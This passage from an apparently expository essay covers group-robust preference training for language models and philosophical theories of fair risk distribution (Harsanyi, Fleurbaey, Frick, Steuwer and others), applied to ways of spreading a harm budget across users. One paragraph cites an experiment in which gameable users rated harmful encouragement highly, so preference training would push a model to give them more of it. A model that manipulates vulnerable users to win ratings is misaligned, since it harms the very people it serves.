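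Chakraborty and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on three pairs of simulated groups, using the Tulu2-7B model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, first by the majority's standards and then by the minority's.

| Groups | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
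| Second pair | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Third pair | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF did best for the minority in every pair. For the majority, a single reward model trained at a ratio of 2 to 1 or 6 to 1 sometimes did slightly better. MaxMin-RLHF's reward models were trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fair comparison is with the first column of results, where its advantage ranges from 1 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

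Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on which of two answers people preferred, without a separate reward model. They minimise the DPO loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They also state the group in the prompt, so different groups can get different answers.

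Their main test used a small model, Gemma-2B, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved results for the worst-off country and narrowed the gaps between countries. During training, it increased the weight on two countries, the second and fifth groups. These were Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in the researchers' list. Japan had the most data of the five, which would suggest that a group can do badly for reasons other than having little data.

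### Very small minorities

A separate reward model for each group works poorly when the worst-off group has supplied little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' results came close only once the minority reached about 20 percent. The error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from that group, so a group with 1 percent of the data can expect an error about ten times as large as if all the data were its own.

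The method learns a set of features from everybody's data, then learns only a few weights for each group. One test used film reviews, where the minority wanted reviews to be positive and short and the majority cared only that they were short. The other used school mathematics, where both groups wanted correct solutions, but the minority wanted detailed explanations and the majority wanted short ones. The table shows the minority's average score.

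| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin / SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin / SharedRep |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.296 / 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.415 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was tiny. In mathematics, sharing did worse than separate models once the minority reached 15 percent, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own. The researchers designed the groups to have something in common, which favours their method.

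### People or prompts

Other robust methods for language models protect against changes in the data rather than protecting the people who fare worst. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train for every distribution of data within a set distance of the training data, because users may send prompts unlike those used in training. After training on one collection of preferences, their models did better on two others, especially on reasoning. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do something similar for changes in what people prefer. Neither method uses group labels.

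*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines protection against changes in group proportions, prompts and preference labels. It assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the labels could be reversed. The best model is then never more than 1 − ρ confident that one answer is better, or 95 percent if ρ is 0.05.

TPO's groups are six clusters of similar texts, so a good result for the worst group does not show that any group of people is well served. Group weighting alone did little. In a test with changed group proportions, it raised a small Qwen model's worst-cluster accuracy from 76.2 to 76.8 percent. Protection against changed prompts raised it to 80.4 percent, and all three methods together raised it to 81.7 percent. Group weighting alone did not help a small Llama model in the same test.

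| Method | Where it looks for the worst case | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | groups of annotators inferred from their choices | people in those groups |
| SharedRep-RLHF | known groups of annotators | people, including small minorities |
| Group robust preference optimisation | labelled groups, such as countries | people, if the labels describe people |
| Distributionally robust RLHF | data close to the training data | performance on unfamiliar prompts |
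| Robust DPO (Xu and colleagues) | preference data close to the training data | performance when preferences change |
| TPO | text clusters, altered prompts, reversed labels | performance when topics, wording or preferences change |

A change in prompts can still affect particular people, such as when a new group of users starts asking different questions. But the methods in the last three rows would treat that the same as a change in what existing users ask.

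All six methods optimise how well answers match preferences, and none limits the harm to each group. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, gameable users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. If MaxMin-RLHF put these users in a group of their own and that group had the lowest reward, training would aim to give them more of that encouragement. To use these methods for a harm budget, a developer would have to replace the preference score with a measure of harm and also require answers to be useful.

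### A group that nobody can serve well

The group with the largest loss may be one whose loss training cannot reduce. In DPO, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the person's actual choice. If one group's choices are no more predictable than coin flips, its average loss cannot fall below 0.69. If another group agrees on 95 percent of choices, a good model could reduce its loss to 0.20. The largest group loss remains 0.69 whether the model predicts the second group's choices well or no better than chance, and the algorithm gradually moves nearly all the weight to the first group.

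Methods without group labels have a related weakness. DRO gives more weight to extreme observations, which statisticians often discard as probable errors. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary could create high-loss data that look like a neglected minority, and they leave open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist such data.

One reply is to compare each group's result with the best achievable for that group. Chakraborty and colleagues call this shortfall the alignment gap, but their training objective uses the reward itself. In the DPO example, the unpredictable group would have a shortfall of zero, so training would focus on the group whose result could be improved. But the developer would need a good estimate of what is achievable. If a group's choices look random because its questions were badly translated, the developer would estimate too small a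 shortfall and miss a problem it could fix.

### Scores that do not compare

A worst-group objective has to compare scores between groups. That comparison can't be determined from preference data, and neither can the comparison of harms between prompts, so adding a constant to one group's rewards could change which group is worst-off. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a rule that the worst-off group is the one with the most varied ideal answers. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change that variety, so the rule can hold only if all groups' rewards have a common zero point.

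The size of a reward difference is also hard to interpret because it reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how much is at stake. In the standard model, a difference of 2 means that people choose the better answer 88 percent of the time, whether the answers differ in the tone of an email or the dose of a medicine.

This objection is weaker for harm. A 0.01 probability of the same injury means the same thing in both groups if the developer measures it equally accurately in each. Different kinds of harm still need a common scale, and an automated judge that works poorly in one language will distort the comparison.

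### Large losses for a small gain

Under a literal worst-group objective, any improvement for the worst-off outweighs any loss to better-off people. Suppose 99 users each have a risk of 0.001 and one user has a risk of 0.01. A new policy would reduce that user's risk to 0.0099 but raise everyone else's to 0.0098. If each user counts as a group, the new policy scores better on the objective, although total expected harm rises from 0.109 to 0.98.

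Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and offer a parameter for trading worst-group results against the average, but leave the choice of its value to future work. Another option is to protect a larger subpopulation. The new policy would raise average risk for the worst tenth of users from 0.0019 to 0.0098, so the policy would fail under CVaR.

A developer can also keep the harm budget alongside the worst-group objective. A total budget of 0.2 expected harms rules out the new policy. This prevents the most extreme trades, but training on the objective could still use up the whole budget to reduce one person's risk very slightly.

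### Bad luck and high risk

Without group labels, an algorithm usually ranks people by the losses they suffered, which depend on luck as well as risk. Under the even policy in the running example, whoever is harmed today appears to be the worst-off user, although everyone had the same risk. If the only data are whether each person was harmed, and less than a fraction α of people were, CVaR is again a multiple of average harm, so the worst-group objective adds no information beyond the average.

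When losses vary in size, the algorithm can help the wrong group. Suppose 45 of the 900 people in one group each suffer a loss of 10 by chance and the others suffer none, while all 100 people in a second group each suffer a loss of 2. The second group is worse off, with an average loss of 2 against 0.5 for the first. But the 100 people with the highest losses include all 45 from the first group, who account for about 80 percent of the total loss in that tail. Hashimoto and colleagues identify this as the worst case for their method, which then improves results for a group that was already doing well.

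*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* offers a remedy, which is to estimate each person's expected loss from a chosen set of characteristics, Z, before looking for the worst subpopulation:

conditional risk = E[loss | Z]

If Z is group membership, the worst tenth in the example is the second group, whose average loss is 2. The choice of Z determines how much of the loss counts as luck. If Z includes everything about a case, even its outcome, the conditional risk is just the loss that occurred. An estimate based only on age misses any risk that depends on age and language together. The few-users policy is even harder to handle this way, because the ten exposed people may share no recorded characteristic.

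## Whether fairness concerns each person's risk or the final outcome

A developer who can tell high risk from bad luck still has to decide which is unfair. Under the even policy in the running example, all 1,000 users have the same risk, but each harm injures only one of them. Some philosophers and economists think the equal risk makes this policy fair, while others think the unequal outcome counts against it.

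Fairness can be judged ex ante, by looking at each person's chances, or ex post, by looking at the final outcome. The ex post method assesses how good each possible outcome would be for everyone together, then averages those assessments, weighted by probability. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) points out that both methods are for choosing before anyone knows the outcome, so "ex post" does not mean judging with hindsight.

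### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published an argument for looking only at totals. It uses the idea of utility, a number for how well things go for a person. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, explains that the theorem combines a condition on individuals, a condition on society and a link between the two:

1. A person's prospects are as good as that person's expected utility.
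2. A policy is as good as the expected value of its results for society, meaning the average goodness of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
3. If everyone's prospects are better under one policy than under another, that policy is better. If everyone's prospects are equally good, so are the policies. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.

The value of any result is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights may differ from person to person, but the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a further argument by Harsanyi for making them equal. He argued that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society, which makes the judge's expected utility the average of everyone's.

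A small example shows how the premises rule out any concern for equality. Suppose a coin toss gives either Ann or Bob a utility of 4 and leaves the other with 0, while the alternative gives each of them 2 for certain. Each person's expected utility is 2 under either option, so by the Pareto principle the options are equally good. If the judge is impartial, Ann having 4 and Bob 0 is as good as the reverse, so by the second premise the toss is as good as either of its results. A split of 4 and 0 must therefore be as good as 2 each.

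If each unharmed user in the running example has a utility of 1 and each harmed user has 0, the expected total is 999 under the even, few-users and rare-day policies. With equal weights, the three policies therefore rank equally under Harsanyi's theorem. This moral theory suits an average limit best. Anyone who thinks one of the three policies is worse has to reject one of the theorem's premises or argue that the utilities leave something out.

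### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize they cannot share. We could give it to Ann or toss a coin. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so the possible results are equally good. But tossing the coin seems fairer, because it gives Bob a chance. If it is better for that reason, a policy can be better than every one of its possible results, which the second premise rules out.

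The philosopher John Broome replies by counting the fair chance as part of the result. Losing a fair draw is then better for Bob than never having had a chance, so the two results no longer have the same value. Fleurbaey adopts this reply as a working assumption, which saves the theorem, but he leaves to future research how much a lost chance is worth. The reply is also hard for a developer to apply, because the cost assigned to an injury would have to vary with the victim's chance of escaping it, and no cost model in use for language models has that information.

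### The choice between the premises

Anyone who wants inequality itself to count has to give up either the second premise or the Pareto principle.

Ex ante egalitarians keep the Pareto principle and apply their concern for equality to people's expected utilities. Fleurbaey objects with an example in which climate change has two possible outcomes. In one, the far north and south gain while the tropics suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Both outcomes distribute well-being much worse than if there were no climate change. But if each person's expected gains and losses cancel out, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while agreeing that it will certainly turn out badly.

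A second complaint is that ex ante egalitarians could never stop tossing coins. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the prospects are unequal again, and another toss would restore equality. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal sensibly reply that people need a fair chance only once, and that a later decision can take into account that they have already had one.

Ex post egalitarians keep the second premise and abandon the Pareto principle. Adler and Sanchirico give an example in which two people, Janet and John, start out equally well off. One policy adds 900 units of well-being to one of them, chosen at random, and the other adds 400 to each. Both would prefer the gamble because it gives each an expected gain of 450. An ex post egalitarian may still choose the 400 each, because the gamble always leaves one person 900 units ahead. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every ex post view with some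 concern for equality must sometimes reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects, and both authors accept this result.

The best defence of overriding Janet and John's agreement is that the agreement depends on ignorance. Someone who knew how the gamble would turn out would see that it is better for one of them and worse for the other. Fleurbaey argues that economists normally put people's informed preferences ahead of their uninformed ones. Since we know in advance that someone will lose, we can side with the loser's informed preference without knowing who the loser will be.

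### Fleurbaey's criterion

The usual ex post formula goes further than this defence can justify. It adds up a function φ of each person's utility, such as the square root, which gives less weight to extra utility the better off someone already is. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 1.5 for certain, or share a gamble in which both get 4 or both get 0 with equal probability. They both prefer the gamble, and it leaves them equally well off whatever the outcome. But the expected sum of the square roots is 2 for the gamble and 2.45 for the safe option, so the formula ranks the gamble lower.

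Fleurbaey solves this by converting each result into its equally distributed equivalent. This is the utility that, if everybody had it, would make a result just as good as the actual one:

equally distributed equivalent = φ⁻¹(the average of φ(utility) over all people)

The value of a policy is the expected value of this number. With square roots, a split of 4 and 0 is worth ((2 + 0) / 2)² = 1 to each person, so a coin toss that decides who gets the 4 is also worth 1. Giving both people 2 is worth 2, and so is an even chance of both getting 4 or both getting 0. The criterion therefore penalises gambles that are certain to leave people with unequal outcomes, but not those in which everyone gets the same outcome.

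He proves that a criterion must essentially take this form if it meets some modest conditions. One is that a policy that is better in every possible outcome must be better overall. Another is that when everyone always shares the same fate, policies must be ranked by their common expected utility. A third is that when there is no risk, making everyone better off must be an improvement.

The drawback of judging fairness by the final outcome is that people whom a decision does not affect can change the verdict. Suppose Bob has a well-being of 2 whatever happens, and Ann chooses between 2 for certain and a coin toss for 4 or 0. If Ann were alone, she would be indifferent. When Bob is counted too, the toss is worth only 1.71 and the safe option is worth 2, because the toss will make Ann either better or worse off than Bob. The same is true if Bob is dead, since past generations face no risk but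 still have a level of well-being to compare with. Fleurbaey proves that if a group can take a shared risk without regard to people who face none, his other conditions imply a weighted sum of utilities. He calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general. He replies in part that it isn't absurd to worry about later generations falling below the level of earlier ones.

### A policy that nobody could reasonably reject

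Contractualism begins with individual complaints instead of totals. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. In one of his examples, a television station worker is suffering painful electric shocks, and helping him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that we should help him however many million viewers are watching, because no viewer's complaint comes close to his. An average limit would add the viewers' complaints together, and enough of them would justify leaving him in pain.

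Contractualists agree about that case but disagree about how strongly a person can complain about a risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante answer, which reduces a complaint in proportion to the probability of harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's central example with numbers. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

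- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and certainly fails the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

If full health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and so would someone who cared only about any one of the other children. Whoever dies, we can tell the parents that we did what was best for their child at the time. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first. He ranks Vaccine 3 last because 1,000 known children can object that it leaves them certain to die.

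Some child is practically certain to die if we use Vaccine 2. Under the ex post answer, that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so we should choose Vaccine 1 and paralyse a leg in each of a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths. The same reasoning counts against air travel and bridge building, which are also almost certain to kill somebody.

At first sight, the ex ante answer has an equally unpleasant consequence. It seems to permit a rule that forces a few people, chosen at random, to undergo dangerous medical experiments, if the rule improves everyone's prospects. Frick replies with a decomposition test, under which every step of a policy must be justifiable to each person at the time of that step. After the draw, nobody can justify the experiment to the person selected. The test also applies to a few-users policy that picks its ten users by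 lot each morning. Even if the draw is fair, the developer must still justify a risk of 0.1 to each of the ten afterwards.

### Victims whom nobody can identify

Rüger argues that the ex ante answer brings back aggregation in another form. In his example, 26 hostages are in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavier glass. A villain will shoot either at the hostage in the ordinary box, who will die, or at the other 25, who will survive but be disfigured, leaving their well-being at 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If we know that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both ex ante and ex post contractualists will save her, because they hold that one death outweighs any number of scars.

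If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Shooting at that box gives each of them an expected utility of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. Shooting at the weak box therefore gives every hostage better prospects, so the ex ante contractualist has to let the person inside die. This verdict depends on the number of other hostages. With 20 others the options tie, and with 19 the verdict reverses, although nobody's injury has become better or worse.

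Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating, and this description has some merit. The number of hostages matters only because it changes each one's own chance of being in the weak box, and if we could ask them, all 26 would tell us to let the villain shoot at that box. But the hostage in the weak box would say so only because the opaque glass hid who was inside.

The dispute affects how we judge the few-users policy. Suppose something about ten users, such as an illness, gives them a risk of 0.1, but the developer does not know who they are. From the developer's standpoint, every user then has the same overall risk as under the even policy, just as before a daily draw. If only this figure counted, a developer could improve its moral position by not finding out who the ten are. Frick blocks the worst abuse by excusing ignorance only where limits on the resources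 for finding out more are justifiable. A developer that could identify the ten with a cheap test would have no excuse. If the test were very expensive, the developer would be excused, even though the ten would be in the same danger.

### The comet over California

Michael Otsuka, who defends the ex post side, devised a series of cases that separate these issues. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses them and adds another. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States. The government can stop it by a method that would cause one man in Florida, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg, or by one that would expose 40 million Californians to a small risk of death. The cases differ in how that risk arises.

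| Case | How the risk arises | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | one Californian, nobody knows who, has a gene that makes the dust fatal | 100% |
| Wheel | a truly random roulette wheel picks one victim | 100% |
| Guns | a separate random device decides each person's fate | 63% |
| Gas (Steuwer's addition) | a gas will almost certainly stay harmless but could kill everyone | 1 in 40 million |

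The expected number of deaths is one in every case. Guns corresponds to the even policy and Gas to the rare-day policy. Dust is an extreme form of the few-users policy, in which only one person is exposed and that person is certain to die.

Otsuka thinks that Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel, since a Californian will certainly die otherwise. The ex post contractualist's answer is less clear when death is not certain. Steuwer suggests ranking the Californians by how badly they fare in each possible result, and reducing the complaint of "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that this person escapes harm. In Guns, the complaint is then 63 percent as strong as one against certain death. In Gas, it is only one 40-millionth as strong, far too weak to outweigh the loss of a leg. An ex post contractualist who still wants to protect the Californians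 from Gas would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints, which Scanlon refused to do for the football viewers.

The ex post answer also depends on who makes the decision. In another of Steuwer's cases, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of any death is about 1 percent, which may be low enough to accept. Every county could then be right to use the chemical, although the state would be wrong to use it everywhere. Similarly, the even policy has a 63 percent chance of harming someone each day in a service with 1,000 users, but only about a 1 percent chance in each of a hundred services with ten users. It is hard to say whom the single service wrongs if the hundred small ones wrong nobody.

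Steuwer proposes reducing a person's complaint when the harm is a matter of real chance, but not when we simply don't know who will be harmed. In Dust, the Californian with the dangerous gene faces certain death even though nobody knows who it is, so Bob should lose his leg. In Wheel, Guns and Gas, nobody faces a risk above 1 in 40 million, so Bob should keep it. Steuwer supports this distinction with a story about a wartime air base, which its original teller could not vouch for. Only one pilot in four survived the assigned missions. Sending half the pilots on one-way flights with more bombs would have saved the other half. The base refused this plan, under which more pilots would have lived but commanders would have sent particular men to certain death.

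One objection is that if strict physical laws govern the universe, everyone's fate is already settled and what we call risk is only our ignorance of it. Steuwer answers that chance can exist at the level of human choices even if particles move predictably, as it does for a coin that nobody has tossed yet. A harder consequence to accept is that Bob would keep his leg even if the wheel killed ten Californians instead of one, because each person's risk would still be small, at 1 in 4 million. Steuwer accepts this but allows exceptions when the number of deaths becomes catastrophic.

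The proposal has a clear advantage over Frick's for the few-users policy. It gives the ten exposed users a complaint against a risk of 0.1 whether or not the developer can identify them, so the developer can't avoid the complaint by not trying to find out who they are.

### Saving a known person

Ex ante contractualism tends to favour people whose danger is concentrated and known. In one of Frick's cases, a miner named Gareth is trapped underground and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could reduce each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Gareth, because his certain death outweighs an extra 2 percentage points of risk to any one of the others.

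Many people care more about saving a person they can identify than one they can't, and Rüger doubts that this has any moral weight. But the argument for rescuing Gareth depends on his risk being far higher than anyone else's, not on knowing his name, and the same reasoning would apply to the ten users under the few-users policy.

With a million other miners, prevention would save 20,000 lives, yet comparing individual complaints would still favour Gareth. Frick agrees that this goes too far and lets the overall loss of life override the contractualist verdict. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could do the same in the vaccine case by pointing to the total loss from a million paralysed legs. He also wonders what contractualism still contributes if its supporters can appeal to totals whenever it gives the wrong answer. In *trading off lives and livelihoods*, Bognar goes further and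 argues against using contractualism for trade-offs in public health emergencies.

### Counting the harm and the risk

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) tries to combine the two answers. On this view, people may object at full strength to the harm that befalls them, and also to the risk they lived under. If someone plays Russian roulette with your head, you can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, you have been wronged by both the risk and the harm.

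A case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau shows why the harm should count in full. One hundred labourers are about to work in a field with a hidden mine, which is certain to injure one of them. You can remove the mine, but doing so will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. On the ex ante view, each labourer's complaint is only a hundredth of the full injury, which makes it a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine in place. On Suikkanen's view, the injured labourer can object to the whole injury, so you should remove the mine.

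A child who dies from Vaccine 2 can object to the death and to having faced a 0.1 percent risk of it, while a child paralysed by Vaccine 1 can object to the paralysis and to having faced a 100 percent risk of it. If complaints about risk weigh enough, the paralysed child has the stronger case and Vaccine 2 should be chosen, as Frick wanted.

The view's weakness is that it allows any weight. Suikkanen shows that some version of it matches whatever verdicts a person already holds about such cases, and he presents this as a strength. But it also means that the view cannot help someone who is undecided about them. And since a certain harm counts both as a harm and as a risk of 100 percent, an ex ante contractualist could say that the second count produces the right answer.

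### Why equal risks make large accidents likelier

A short calculation shows where the conflict in Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* comes from. Suppose that user i suffers harm with probability pᵢ, independently of everyone else. The variance of the number harmed is the sum of the individual variances:

variance = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ²

The first sum on the right is the expected number of harms, which the budget fixes. The sum of the squares is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so equal risks give the largest variance. At the other extreme, a policy that harms one chosen user every day has zero variance, even though it is appalling for that user.

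Two people are enough to show what this means for someone who judges a policy only by the number of deaths. Let their risks be p and q, with a fixed sum, and let u(k) be the value of a result with k deaths. The probability of two deaths is pq, the probability of exactly one is p + q − 2pq, and the probability of none is 1 − p − q + pq. The expected value of the policy is therefore

a constant + pq × (u(0) + u(2) − 2u(1))

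Making the risks more equal increases pq. This is an improvement only if u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1), which means that an even chance of no deaths or two deaths is better than one certain death. Keeney calls this attitude risk prone. Someone averse to catastrophes has the opposite attitude, so they would prefer the risk to fall more heavily on one person. With more people, the same calculation applies to any two of them.

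When individual risks are small and independent, the conflict is slight. If the developer expects one harm a day, the variance in the daily number of harms can't exceed 1, however it divides the risk. A developer who fears disasters should worry much more about faults that affect everyone at once, as under the rare-day policy.

The conflict also depends on judging a policy by the number of deaths alone. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* avoids this with a formula that accounts separately for the number of deaths, the equality of risks beforehand and the equality of the outcome. This seems to fit how people think, since *Equity in Social Risk* found that both kinds of equality affect people's judgements of fairness.

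A technical note, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested Keeney's conflict by offering a choice between the certain death of one unknown member of a population and an independent risk to every member with the same expected number of deaths. Its results suggest that most people are averse to catastrophes and would choose the certain death. But each person's risk is the same in both options, so the finding is about attitudes to the number of deaths and does not show that people are indifferent to who bears the risk.

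Fleurbaey thinks the majority is mistaken. When the expected number of deaths is the same, his criterion ranks a hazard that will certainly kill one unknown person as the worst, independent risks as less bad, and a hazard that kills everyone or no one as the least bad. The last kind has the best chance of killing nobody, and it never kills only an unlucky minority. He thinks catastrophes seem especially terrible because they might prevent later generations from existing, so an evaluation that already includes those generations needs no further penalty.

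### Ranking the three policies

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, compares similar patterns of risk using contaminated food as an example. An outbreak may kill everyone or no one, the deaths may be scattered, or they may all be among the elderly. He distinguishes four things an evaluator might care about and measures each with the same function, which squares the average of the square roots.

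The table applies his method to the running example, with a utility of 1 for an unharmed user and 0 for a harmed one. Each figure is the total loss that would be as bad as the policy if all 1,000 users were certain to bear an equal share of it. A higher figure means a worse policy.

| What the evaluator cares about | Even | Few-users | Rare-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total (Harsanyi) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
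| Unequal prospects | 1.000 | 1.026 | 1.000 |
| Each person's exposure to risk | 1.999 | 1.900 | 1.999 |
| Unequal results (Fleurbaey's criterion) | 1.998 | 1.998 | 1.000 |
| Catastrophes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.999 |

Someone who wants people to have equal prospects has a reason to oppose the few-users policy, but no basis for choosing between the even policy and the rare-day policy. Someone who wants equal results would strongly prefer the rare-day policy and see almost no difference between the other two, which differ only in the fourth decimal place. On most days, both of those policies leave a few people injured and a large majority uninjured. Someone averse to catastrophes would reject the rare-day policy, which a CVaR limit on daily totals also rules out, but would accept the few-users policy and prefer it very slightly to the even policy, for the reason Keeney gave.

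In the third row, where the evaluator cares about exposure to risk, the few-users policy does best because it leaves 990 people completely safe. This looks perverse, and Bovens finds the reasoning almost ludicrous for food safety, where it would mean letting the elderly die so that nobody else has to worry. He thinks it can be reasonable elsewhere. If base jumping and urban cycling kill equally many people, society might spend its money on cycling safety because the few jumpers chose their high risk, whereas the ten users in the running example did not choose theirs.

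Contractualists disagree mainly about the few-users policy. On Frick's view, it is the worst of the three if the developer can identify the ten users at risk, because their complaints are then a hundred times as strong as anyone's under the even policy. If no reasonable effort would identify them, all three policies tie. On Steuwer's view, the few-users policy is the worst whether or not the ten can be identified, provided that something about them has already settled who is exposed. On Suikkanen's view too, a victim of the few-users policy has the strongest objection, having lived under a risk of 0.1, while victims of the other two policies suffer the same harm after a risk of 0.001. By contrast, an ex post contractualist who reduces the worst-off user's complaint by that user's chance of escaping harm would find the rare-day policy by far the easiest to justify, because the worst-off user,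 whoever that turns out to be, is hardly ever harmed under it but is harmed on almost two days in three under the other two.

For an ex post egalitarian, the even and few-users policies are nearly tied only if the evaluation covers a single day. Over a hundred days, the even policy harms nearly all its victims only once, but the few-users policy harms the same ten people about ten times each if they remain exposed. If each further injury leaves a person worse off, the few-users policy produces a much more unequal outcome, and egalitarians who care about outcomes begin to agree with those who care about prospects. Compensation could reduce the inequality if money can make up for the injury. *Evaluating life or death prospects* shows that the two concerns are easier to satisfy together when each person's outcome can take only two values, such as life or death, but repeated injuries allow more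 than two.

Another weakness of the ex post preference for the rare-day policy is that it assumes the 1,000 users are the whole of society, so that everyone suffers alike on the bad day. Suppose instead that they live in a city of a million people and the system never harms the other 999,000. The rare-day policy's figure under Fleurbaey's criterion then rises from 1.000 to 1.999, against 2.000 for the other two policies, which almost eliminates its advantage. This happens because the criterion takes unaffected people into account.

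Of these concerns, only an aversion to catastrophes makes the rare-day policy worse than the even one. A developer who wants to rule out the rare-day policy has to defend that aversion or show that a thousand injuries at once do more damage than a thousand separate ones. Simultaneous injuries often would do more damage, for instance because hospitals could not treat everybody in time. But that extra damage should be counted as harm, which makes the rare-day policy's expected harm higher than that of the others.

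## Rules for dividing a harm budget among people

To apply any view of fairness, a developer needs a rule for how much risk each person may bear. Some rules depend only on the total risk, while others forbid any risk that doesn't benefit the person who bears it. The rules are easier to compare at the same level of usefulness, so suppose the developer in the two-group example needs a total reward of 22. Let pᵢ be person i's risk of harm.

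### Least total harm

The simplest rule adds up everyone's risk and makes the sum as small as possible:

minimise Σ pᵢ, subject to total reward ≥ 22

In the earlier calculation, the minimum for this reward under any rule was 0.11 expected harms, all of which fall on the ten vulnerable users, at a risk of 0.011 each.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that minimising expected harm reliably minimises actual harm over many similar decisions, because luck evens out. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, about 100 more people a year will die without them. The argument does not carry over to rare, isolated decisions. A 0.001 chance of killing 50 people involves half as many expected deaths as a 0.1 chance of killing one, but someone who faces that choice once cannot know which option will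 lead to fewer deaths. A chatbot with millions of conversations a day is more like the seat belt case, except for faults that affect all users at once.

Hansson's main objection is that the rule can put too much risk on one person. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 percent chance of dying. The rule says to send him in, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending him would be unfair to him. With these numbers, refusing would add about nine expected deaths among the neighbours and the repairman combined. The objection is more convincing with 1,000 neighbours, when the rule would still send the repairman to a likely death to reduce expected deaths by only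 0.1.

### Equal risk and maximin

Equal individual risk requires pᵢ to be the same for everyone. At a reward of 22, each user has a risk of 0.002 and the total is 0.2 expected harms. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to face more risk than anyone else to make the system useful. But the total is nearly twice as high as it needs to be, and the extra harm falls on ninety people who could have been completely safe.

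Maximin looks only at whoever has the highest risk:

minimise the largest pᵢ, subject to total reward ≥ 22

In this example, the rule also gives everyone a risk of 0.002. Unlike an equality rule, it never gives a reason for levelling down. It suits people who think the most exposed person has the strongest complaint. Its great weakness is that a tiny improvement for that person outweighs any loss to everybody else, as in the earlier case where total expected harm rose from 0.109 to 0.98.

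### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians agree that the worse off matter more, but not that they matter infinitely more. Their rule is to

maximise Σ E[g(wᵢ)]

where wᵢ is how well off person i ends up, and g is a function such as the square root, as in the usual ex post formula. A large enough loss to better-off people can outweigh a gain to someone worse off.

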